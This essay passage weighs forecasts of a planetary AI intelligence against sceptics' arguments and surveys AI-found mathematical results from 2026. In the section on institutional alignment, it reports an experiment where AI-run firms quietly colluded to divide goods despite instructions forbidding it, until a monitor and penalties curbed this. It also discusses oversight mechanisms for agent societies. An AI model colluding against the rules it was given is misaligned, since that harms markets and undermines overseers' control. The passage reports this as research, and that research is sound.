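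Kim and colleagues checked Gemini's ability to tell voices apart on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number, and when there were two speakers, it assigned 82 per cent of the text to the right one. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check couldn't show whether Gemini would recognise one person thinking aloud as one person. The study's definition of a conflict of perspectives includes one person muttering "wait, that can't be right" to themselves.

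To test whether the inner conversation helps, Kim and colleagues studied a much smaller model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and chose a feature that becomes active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to reach a target from a given set of numbers. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent.

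That large gain may have little to do with conversation. Suppressing the surprise feature reduced conversational behaviour but lowered accuracy only to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy only about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results against the target about six more times per puzzle, which would help at Countdown in any style of thinking.

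Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that many features that seemed to mark reasoning simply respond to words such as "wait". They studied 248 of the features that responded less easily to single words, and none tracked reasoning reliably when the wording changed. They did not test the surprise feature, which Kim and colleagues had selected in a different way. Their result casts doubt on what that feature means, but not on the rise in accuracy.

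The training experiments are better evidence that the habit is useful. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format, yet it began to question itself more. They also compared copies first trained on imitation dialogues with copies first trained on monologues. After 40 training steps, the dialogue group solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles and the monologue group 28 per cent. In a second small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. However, the first model caught up without any such preparation, partly by adopting conversational habits, and its changes of perspective became rarer again later in training. More switching isn't always better, and *SteadyThought* (2026) presents a method for training models not to switch too readily.

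Kim and colleagues decline to "take sides" on whether the text comes from a simulated group or from one mind imagining a group. The *Science* article makes the stronger claim that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks. The experiments don't support that claim, because the direct interventions used small models and mostly arithmetic puzzles. They do show that one model can learn a useful habit of arguing with itself. But its voices all share the same knowledge and the same gaps, whereas the members of a real society know different things. And if a dialogue inside one model is enough to make a society, then a single giant model owned by one company is a society too, and the article's view is no longer an alternative to the picture it was meant to replace.

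### A patchwork of specialists

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack some of the necessary skills. In their example, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. A fourth hands out the work and assembles a financial report that none of them could produce alone. There might be no clear moment when AGI arrives, so they propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no single member could, across a wide enough range of subjects.

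Proponents of a society of AI agents mainly cite cost. Suppose the best model charges a dollar per task and always succeeds, while a cheap specialist charges five cents and succeeds nine times in ten. Trying the specialist first and sending its failures to the best model costs fifteen cents per task on average, provided someone can recognise the failures. Businesses would have good reason to build such a network. But the hardest tenth of the tasks still goes to the best model, so the network is cheaper than using that model alone but no more capable.

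Single models also have fewer gaps in their abilities now. In late 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models failed at software tasks that take people more than three hours. A year later, the leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But differences in access will last longer than differences in skill. A hospital's agent can read the hospital's records and a bank's agent can move the bank's money, while an outside agent can do neither, however skilled it is. A patchwork of agents is therefore useful even when every member is highly capable.

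### Institutional alignment

Most developers currently align a model with what people want partly by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that the method can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which roles and rules govern what agents do. A court works because the judge, the attorneys and the jury each have a defined part, whoever fills it. Similarly, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias, and other agents would audit the department.

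Tomašev and colleagues propose more of the mechanisms such a society would need. Each agent would have a verified identity tied to a legal owner and pay a deposit that it would lose if it misbehaved. Tamper-proof logs would record its actions, and automatic controls would slow a market in trouble. They argue that agents' visible dealings with each other may be easier to regulate than the hidden reasoning of a single powerful model. They also want to keep the agents' market separate from the open internet and the financial system, but they admit that every connection that makes the market useful also allows harm to spread beyond it.

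Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested a small version of this idea in *Institutional AI* (2026). Two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, and could raise their profits by quietly dividing the goods between them. With no governance, severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of 90 runs. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When a monitor checked the market results against public rules and a controller imposed penalties, severe collusion fell to five runs, or 5.6 per cent.

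The experiment is good evidence that enforcing rules works better than urging agents to follow them. But it was an easy case, because there were only two firms and the researchers knew in advance what collusion would look like. A society of a trillion agents would produce harms that no existing rule covered. Having agents audit one another helps less if the auditors run on the same model and overlook the same things.

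### People's place in the society

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, offers a third picture in his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that the AI industry is building "a brain for the world", by which he means something "extremely personalized" that companies provide and everyone uses. This is closer to a utility than to a society, though his phrase recalls the global brain. He expects gradual change in which "wonders become routine".

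| Version | Members | What people are for | Is the outcome good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heylighen | People and their technology, with AI as a partner | Testing ideas against the world | Yes, after a dangerous transition |
| Evans and colleagues | Billions of people and perhaps trillions of agents | Sharing the work and checking power | "Neither utopian nor dystopian" |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Specialised agents, perhaps with some people | Coordinating and verifying, or doing narrow tasks | Uncertain, so safeguards must come first |
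| Altman | The industry's AI systems and their users | Supplying ideas and deciding limits | Very good, if AI is aligned and widely shared |

Heylighen disagrees most sharply with Evans and colleagues, writing in *Science*, about conflict. He expects a better network to reduce it, while they consider it useful and want to build disagreement into the system so that no part of it regulates itself. Their proposal is easier to believe because it doesn't require global agreement on values, but they also promise much less than omnibenevolence.

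Evans and colleagues insist that people remain "in the loop", but this would be difficult with a trillion agents, or 125 for every person alive. If each agent made one decision a minute that deserved a human check, everyone on Earth would have to check about two decisions a second, day and night. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human verification could become infeasible at this scale. People could still write the rules and inspect a sample. Such oversight is a reason to want people in charge, but Evans and colleagues never show that a society of agents would solve fewer problems without them. Heylighen did have an argument that people were needed, since he relied on them for contact with the world.

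## The case that civilisation already improves itself, without an explosion

Both versions of the forecast put the self-improving network in the future. Some sceptics answer that civilisation is already a distributed intelligence, and that it has been improving itself for thousands of years without an explosion. People invented writing, printing and computers, and each invention helped later people to invent more, although nobody directed the process or understood all of it.

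### A network thousands of years old

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made this case in a March 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply on a personal website, quotes his central claim that recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at making itself better, happens to human civilisation as a whole and not to individuals. In Chiang's example, it took the combined populations of the United States and Europe in 1942 to put together the Manhattan Project. The physicists depended on miners, machinists, teachers and farmers. On this argument, a machine as clever as one person would be no better able to design its successor than one person is.

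Chiang also doubted that anyone could keep improving a mind's generality. A programmer improving a compiler knows that the new version should produce equivalent programs that run faster. Someone trying to make an AI better at everything doesn't know in advance what problems it will face or what a correct answer will look like. In a passage that The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* quotes, Chiang expects that generality can be improved somewhat, but not without limit.

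There may well be a limit, but Chiang's argument gives no reason to put it near the human level. Since 2021, language models have improved in law, chemistry and programming at the same time, although their basic training is to predict the next piece of text. *Until Its Time Comes* also objects that AI develops inside civilisation, in constant contact with its users and their data. Chiang's argument works against a sealed machine, an idea Heylighen had already rejected, but it doesn't show how fast civilisation will improve once AI is part of it.

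The French AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote the widely used AI programming library Keras, published "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Yudkowsky quotes much of it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions. He says a gifted child born ten thousand years ago would have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never have seen writing. He adds that even today, people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. He concludes that improving a brain without improving its surroundings achieves little, like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory.

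Chollet points out that self-improving systems are common. Robots help build better robots, an empire's conquests pay for further conquests, and invested money earns more money to invest. In the AI Podcast Clips interview *François Chollet*, he agrees that people can accelerate any kind of problem-solving, but says that speeding up one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example is science. It has gained far more people and much better instruments, yet he thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century. As knowledge grows, researchers train for longer and specialise in narrower fields.

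A feedback loop can produce steady progress. Suppose the effort going into a science doubles every twenty years, and that after each twenty years' worth of discoveries, the next discovery takes twice as much effort. Discoveries then arrive at a constant rate, even though each one helps with the next. But a constant rate can be very fast. If AI made the effort double every year instead, and difficulty still depended only on how much people had already discovered, progress would settle at twenty times its old speed. So even if Chollet's observation is correct, it doesn't show that science with AI will keep to its historical pace.

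Civilisation has not improved at a very steady pace. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* mentions Farrell and Shalizi's view that the singularity already happened two centuries ago, with industrialisation. If they are right, civilisation has sped up abruptly at least once without anyone building a superhuman mind. This supports the sceptics' idea that civilisation is the system that improves, but weakens their claim that the improvement will be gradual.

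### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky wanted only to show that Chollet's reasons don't rule out an intelligence explosion, not to prove that one will happen.

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the problems in our world are mostly orderly, and gives the example of a coin that may be biased. Someone who began with no idea of the bias and has seen M heads and N tails should give the next head a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two-thirds. A rule that always answers 73 per cent does slightly better on a coin with exactly that bias and worse on most others. The learning rule is more general, and a person who can also spot alternating heads and tails is more general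 still. This answers Chollet's point well, since one mind can be more general than another without being good at everything.

Yudkowsky likes to test each of Chollet's arguments by applying it to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee also depends on its body, its surroundings and its group, but that didn't prevent humans from becoming far more capable. We also can't infer much about machines from the limits of human geniuses, because Einstein's brain had nearly the same design as everyone else's.

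He also uses the example of the board game Go, in which people had built up skill over centuries of recorded games and teaching. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with none of that knowledge and surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself. So a single system can sometimes outdo everything civilisation has learned about a subject. But Go, like mathematics, is a closed world, and a biologist can't use self-play to find out what a drug does to a liver.

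Chollet claimed that self-improving systems show linear or S-shaped progress in practice, never exponential. Yudkowsky rightly replies that a graph of world GDP refutes this. People look for ways around bottlenecks when they appear, which is why the economy did not run out of wheat in the year 1200. But exponential growth is not an explosion, because the doubling time doesn't shorten.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress looks linear. He blames "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", and wouldn't expect the same problem inside a single unified agent. This explanation may support the case for Good's machine, but it weakens the case for a planetary network, because billions of people and agents with different owners would need budgets, rules and referees. Evans and colleagues want to build such institutions deliberately. Yudkowsky also recalls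 an online chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together. One game proves little, but he takes it as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently. If they do, that counts against Heylighen at least as much as against Chollet.

In 2017 Chollet could fairly describe AI systems as specialists in extremely narrow tasks, such as playing Go or sorting images, but general-purpose language models have made that description out of date. His timeline for superhuman AI, "developed collectively over centuries", now looks much too slow. Yudkowsky imagined an "AGI Zero" that might overtake human reasoning as AlphaGo Zero had overtaken human Go. The first general systems instead learned from civilisation's writing, which fits Chollet's account of where intelligence is stored.

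Chollet also makes a different argument in a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further improvements soon become marginal. On this view, progress could speed up for a time but would level off as minds came close to the best possible use of their information. A network of nearly perfect minds could still gain from having more of them, running them faster or giving them more to work with.

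### Experiments take time

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, accepted more of the forecast than most sceptics. In *Thinkism* (2008), he thought it very possible that an intelligence greater than ours would emerge by 2045, probably from Google, as a "World Wide Computer on the internet", but he expected "not much" to happen the next day.

Kelly was attacking a scenario in which a new AI takes over the Internet's unused computing power within hours and solves the problem of how proteins fold a few hours later. It then emails orders to laboratories and receives the parts for advanced nanotechnology by courier within two days. He calls the mistake "thinkism", the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, and greater intelligence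 doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. A computer simulation can run faster than a cell, but researchers still have to check it against real cells at the speed those cells work.

Both sides could later cite progress on protein folding. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could, without a new experiment for each protein. But DeepMind had trained it on well over a hundred thousand structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory over several decades, and its success did not quickly lead to nanotechnology.

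Kelly goes too far in writing that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Johannes Kepler discovered the shape of Mars's orbit by thinking hard about observations Tycho Brahe had already made. Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose finding a treatment takes ten rounds of tests, each lasting two years and depending on the one before. Thinking faster between rounds would barely shorten the twenty years. If researchers chose better tests and needed only three rounds, the work would take six years, though it could never take less than the two years needed for a single round.

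Kelly himself expected AI to accelerate discovery significantly. His argument therefore rules out a sudden transformation but allows a very large one over the few decades that Heylighen had in mind.

### Thorstad's demand for evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad asks what growth the forecast of an intelligence explosion requires and whether anyone has shown that such growth will happen. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI will then improve at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

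At an ordinary growth rate of 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. If intelligence doubles every two years, it takes twenty. In Bostrom's main mathematical model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad stresses that such growth has to last. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that world population would become infinite in 2026 if it continued to follow a hyperbolic curve. It is now late 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion.

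Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- A claim this extraordinary needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find, as fish do once the easy ones have gone from a pond.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

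Thorstad then examines two arguments for sustained growth. The first is Chalmers's proposal that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, whose design abilities were somewhat better than average, helped to create the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer.

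Bostrom's argument is more structured. He says intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If the system does its own research, effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, the growth rate is then proportional to I, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², so growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity in finite time. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and growth is linear, as Chollet reported for science.

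The outcome therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes. Bostrom supported the hyperbolic case with a thought experiment based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If constant effort had doubled a system's intelligence every 18 months, recalcitrance would have fallen in inverse proportion to its intelligence. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since it took about eighteen times as much research to keep Moore's law going. Transistor counts also rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a convincing criticism of Bostrom's evidence, but it doesn't show what recalcitrance will be when AI systems do the research.

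Self-improvement may avoid a near standstill even if recalcitrance doesn't fall, but small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a machine whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, by analogy with chess. A machine with an intelligence of 10,000 would then improve only four times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10, and its growth would be barely more than linear. According to the post, this kind of diminishing return is very plausible for machine design, but nobody knows.

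Thorstad's point about computing power is less secure. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, among other measures. But on the usual rating scale, every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly improves its odds exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a measure that grows exponentially. One candidate now is the length of the software tasks AI can finish, which has risen rapidly. Still, nobody knows whether a task that takes twice as long needs twice the intelligence, so whether intelligence is accelerating depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

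Tom Davidson and a co-author answer sceptics such as Thorstad in *rebooting the singularity*. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. By Thorstad's own figures, a doubling every two years would fall far short of Bostrom's model, but it would still produce a thousandfold increase in twenty years, soon enough for either version of the planetary forecast. Thorstad has shown that the case for explosive growth is incomplete, but not that the forecast needs growth that extreme.

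### Capable AI in a slow society

More recently, some writers have accepted rapid progress in AI but doubted that society will change as fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart opinions on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential to transform the world and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and so, surprisingly, do some of the industry's harshest critics. Defenders of existing professions and rules often take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously, and have founded a research organisation to do so.

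Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Their position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

Their main example is medicine. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI cut discovery to a week, the drug would still take about eight years, and further improvements in AI drug discovery would make little difference. If regulators and researchers also found a safe way to halve the testing time, it would take about four. Kapoor and colleagues go beyond identifying trials as the bottleneck, where sceptics often stop, and ask what prevents computer simulations from replacing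 some tests and how regulators might change.

This is the most plausible sceptical position in 2026, because it does not depend on AI remaining weak. It also applies to the farmer with the blighted maize. A network might find a treatment in minutes, but the farmer might then wait years for permission to spray it.

However, the obstacles are greater in some fields than in others. A mathematician can use a new proof on the day it appears, and an AI company can change its own research methods without asking a regulator. If progress in AI speeds up further progress, it will probably do so first in fields like these, where institutions slow it least. People who use AI to cause harm don't wait for approval either, so Kapoor and colleagues want society to invest much more in resilience. Competition could also weaken the obstacles, since companies and countries that adapt sooner may gain an advantage.

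Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They plan to test this regularly. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Their doubts are therefore partly about what AI can do, as well as what society will do with it.

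### What would prove the sceptics wrong

The sceptics have raised three objections. Chollet denies that progress is accelerating. Thorstad allows that it may accelerate but expects it to level off. Kapoor and colleagues think that even very rapid progress in AI would reach most of society slowly. Any of the three would weaken the forecast, but evidence for one may not support the others. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly distinguishes feedback loops that explode from those that only multiply the speed of progress and those that soon stop.

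The claim that improvement is not accelerating would fail if equal percentage gains, on a scale chosen in advance, took less and less time over several rounds of improvement, and extra spending alone couldn't explain the speed-up. A single breakthrough would not be enough. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) applies a different test, objecting that no AI architecture has shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a self-improvement loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers together, without any program rewriting itself. Chollet should accept this, since he thinks civilisation improves itself in just this way. The speed that matters is therefore how fast the whole system improves, however much of the work people still do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns that useful help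 with research is not yet evidence of a sustained loop.

The claim that growth will level off is harder to test. On the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate at a tenth of the final ceiling is still nine-tenths of what it was at the start, so the early part looks almost exactly like exponential growth. No observation can refute the claim that there is some ceiling, because physics guarantees one. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to infer that something is harmless because it has a limit, since even a supernova is not infinitely hot. A sceptic therefore needs to say roughly where the ceiling is. For example, the claim that AI will level off near the best human experts would fail if systems passed those experts by a wide margin in many fields and kept improving. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) claimed more specifically that data and hardware would limit the growth of intelligence because better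 algorithms could not drive an explosion. That would fail if algorithms alone kept producing accelerating gains with fixed data and hardware.

The claim that society will slow AI's effects would be wrong if heavily regulated fields changed as quickly as the technology without reforming first. One sign would be if promising molecules became approved drugs much faster under the same trial rules. If this happened after regulators had accepted simulated tests, it would support Kapoor and colleagues, who expect reform to release the benefits. The number of people using AI is weaker evidence, because every doctor in a hospital could consult a chatbot daily without much change in how the hospital treats patients.

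## What it could mean to surpass what people can imagine

The sceptics question how fast and how far abilities will grow, but even very fast growth need not produce anything unimaginable. Heylighen writes that we "simply cannot imagine" the global brain's level of intelligence, yet he has described in some detail what it would do for us. Calling an ability unimaginable could mean that we couldn't predict what the system would do next, picture what it would achieve, or understand its achievements even with a full explanation. It could also mean that the system would outperform us by an enormous factor. Each meaning needs different evidence. The first is the least demanding, and a chess program met it in the 1990s.

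### Unpredictable moves

Vinge once tried to write a story about "the first amplified human", and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer can't work out what a much cleverer character would think of, because a writer who could would be just as clever.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses chess to make the argument. (Arbital is an online encyclopaedia that Yudkowsky helped to write.) If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, you could play those moves yourself and be at least as good as it was. So a weaker player can't predict all its moves. The weaker player can still be very confident that Deep Blue will win. Yudkowsky's term for this combination of doubt about the actions and confidence about the outcome is "Vingean uncertainty".

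You can expect to lose to a chess program without being able to predict its moves. Suppose that in every position you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and that a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your estimates. You would have the same expectations about either program's next move, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that surprises you, it has probably found something better than you saw, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

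So a system with unpredictable moves need not be mysterious, and Vinge's "opaque wall" doesn't follow from the chess argument. But we can predict the winner only because we know Deep Blue is trying to win. A planetary network whose users want different things may have no such aim, and then we could predict neither its actions nor their outcome. Still, Arbital points out that if we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for. Similarly, we could expect almost any very capable network to secure energy and computing power, though that would tell us little about what living with it would be like.

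### Results that nobody expected

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from his dream of a system that could take one of his papers, fill in the details of the proofs and verify them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, he admits that he "failed to imagine" AI finding the proofs themselves in less than five years. He knew in 2022 what it would mean to find a proof, but he didn't expect AI to do it so soon.

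Experts can be surprised by how a problem is solved as well as by when. Mathematicians have long tried to find how many colours it takes to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years they knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four, using a network of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with four colours. In 2026 OpenAI's AI ruled out five by showing that any five-colouring could be turned into a more regular kind, and that no colouring of that kind exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the AI's method was a clever search for a larger network.

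Gasarch hadn't thought of this, but he could summarise it in a few lines once he had seen it. Mathematicians had studied similar regular colourings decades earlier. A person in 1900 could hardly have imagined a search engine, but could have learned to use one in an afternoon. If "beyond imagination" only means that the results will surprise us, the forecast is probably true, but the same forecast would have been true in most recent centuries.

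### Could some answers be closed to us?

A much stronger claim is that no person could understand the results, however long they studied. The physicist David Deutsch denies this in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he argues that people are "universal explainers". He draws on computing, where any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow a program too. Deutsch thinks explanation works similarly, so a being who can create explanations at all can eventually understand anything that can be explained. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people could use machines to make up the difference.

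Monkeys can't grasp some ideas that humans can, and in 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn saw no reason why human minds should be free of such limits. He suspected that we can't understand the link between brain and consciousness.

Deutsch can reply that monkeys don't explain anything, so they haven't crossed a threshold that we have. This is plausible, but his analogy with computers doesn't establish it, because a clerk who follows a translation program by hand can produce good Chinese without understanding a word. McGinn's view is also difficult to establish, because nobody can give an example of an idea that people are unable to learn, and a problem that has gone unsolved for centuries may just be hard. In practice, explanations may become too long to get through in a lifetime well before they become impossible for people to understand.

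### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. If they lie where Bernhard Riemann thought, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

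*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read twenty pages every day would finish in about 34 years. Alpöge and Claude had taken months to find the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof because experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, the code compiled, it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted every step.

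Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one in everyday problems. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If someone hands you a list of 300 names, you need to check only 44,850 pairs. But finding such a list among three billion users means searching a number of possible groups that has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method much better than trying them all. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still open in early December 2026, though most experts think the answer is no. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96 per cent.

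People can therefore rely on an answer that they could not have found and don't yet understand. But they have to understand the question. Gasarch (2026) warns in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that a computer may correctly check a different theorem from the one they meant. The answer must also be checkable. To end a civil war, a network might propose a plan that no diplomat could understand and no program could certify. We could therefore have reason to trust the network in mathematics long before we did in politics.

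People have also begun to understand the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the shorter version proves the same theorems. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but its central inequality still depends on thirteen statements that the guide does not prove.

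Some of the difficulty in reading AI proofs comes from poor writing. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and Gasarch reports that even experts found most of them hard to read. Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of one and got it. This is some evidence for Deutsch's view, but it comes only from mathematics, and a proof that nobody manages to simplify would attract less notice than one that has been simplified.

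### Limits on any mind

"Far beyond us" has its most definite meaning when performance is measured, because we can then ask how large the factor is and whether it can keep growing. For some tasks, mathematicians can now answer exactly. Multiplying two matrices (square grids of numbers) is among the most common operations in computing. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows, and researchers spent more than fifty years lowering that exponent. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon gave an independent proof of the same result. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent.

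For grids with a million rows, the exponents give these approximate counts, ignoring the constant factors that differ between methods:

| Method | Exponent | Steps | Improvement on schoolbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1,000,000 trillion | – |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 72,000 trillion | 14 times |
| Best by 2024 | 2.371 | 170 trillion | 5,900 times |
| Best possible | 2.25 | 32 trillion | 32,000 times |

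For matrices with a million rows, the best possible multiplication method takes about 30,000 times fewer steps than the schoolbook one, and no intelligence will ever improve on its order of growth. People had come within a factor of about five of this limit before AI took over. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have saved another factor of 32. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how the proof excludes this. If some method beat 9/4, researchers could use it repeatedly to compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows. The paper also gives a minimum for each matrix size, which at a million rows is 16 trillion multiplications or divisions. Spreading the work across more computers wouldn't reduce that total.

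Other tasks become harder much more quickly. To find the permanent of a square grid of numbers, you multiply together one number from each row and column, then add up the products for every possible choice. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is calculated the same way, except that half the products are subtracted, which gives ad − bc. A grid with 20 rows has 2.4 million trillion such products, but the minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps.

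On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰. This result is called VP ≠ VNP, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls it the year's most important in the field "for now". There is still a vast gap between the proven minimum and the best known method. For 1,000 rows, Anthropic's formula gives a minimum of about three million steps if its unspecified constant is 1, while the best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. A superhuman mind might find a far better method within that gap.

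Limits that researchers suspect but have not proved are less secure. In 1999 two computer scientists proposed the exponential time hypothesis, that each variable added to a certain kind of logic puzzle must multiply the time needed to solve it by at least some fixed factor. Other researchers derived many further limits from it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation that followed within a month. Anyone who names a limit on future intelligence should therefore say whether it has been proved.

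The physical world sets a different kind of limit, because small measurement errors can grow. In AI Impacts' pinball example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the width of a disk. A player who measured five times more precisely could predict only one more bounce. The weather behaves similarly. Meteorologists usually put the limit of day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks, though nobody has proved that figure. Useful forecasts already reach roughly ten days, so a perfect forecaster might add only a few more.

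### How much room is left?

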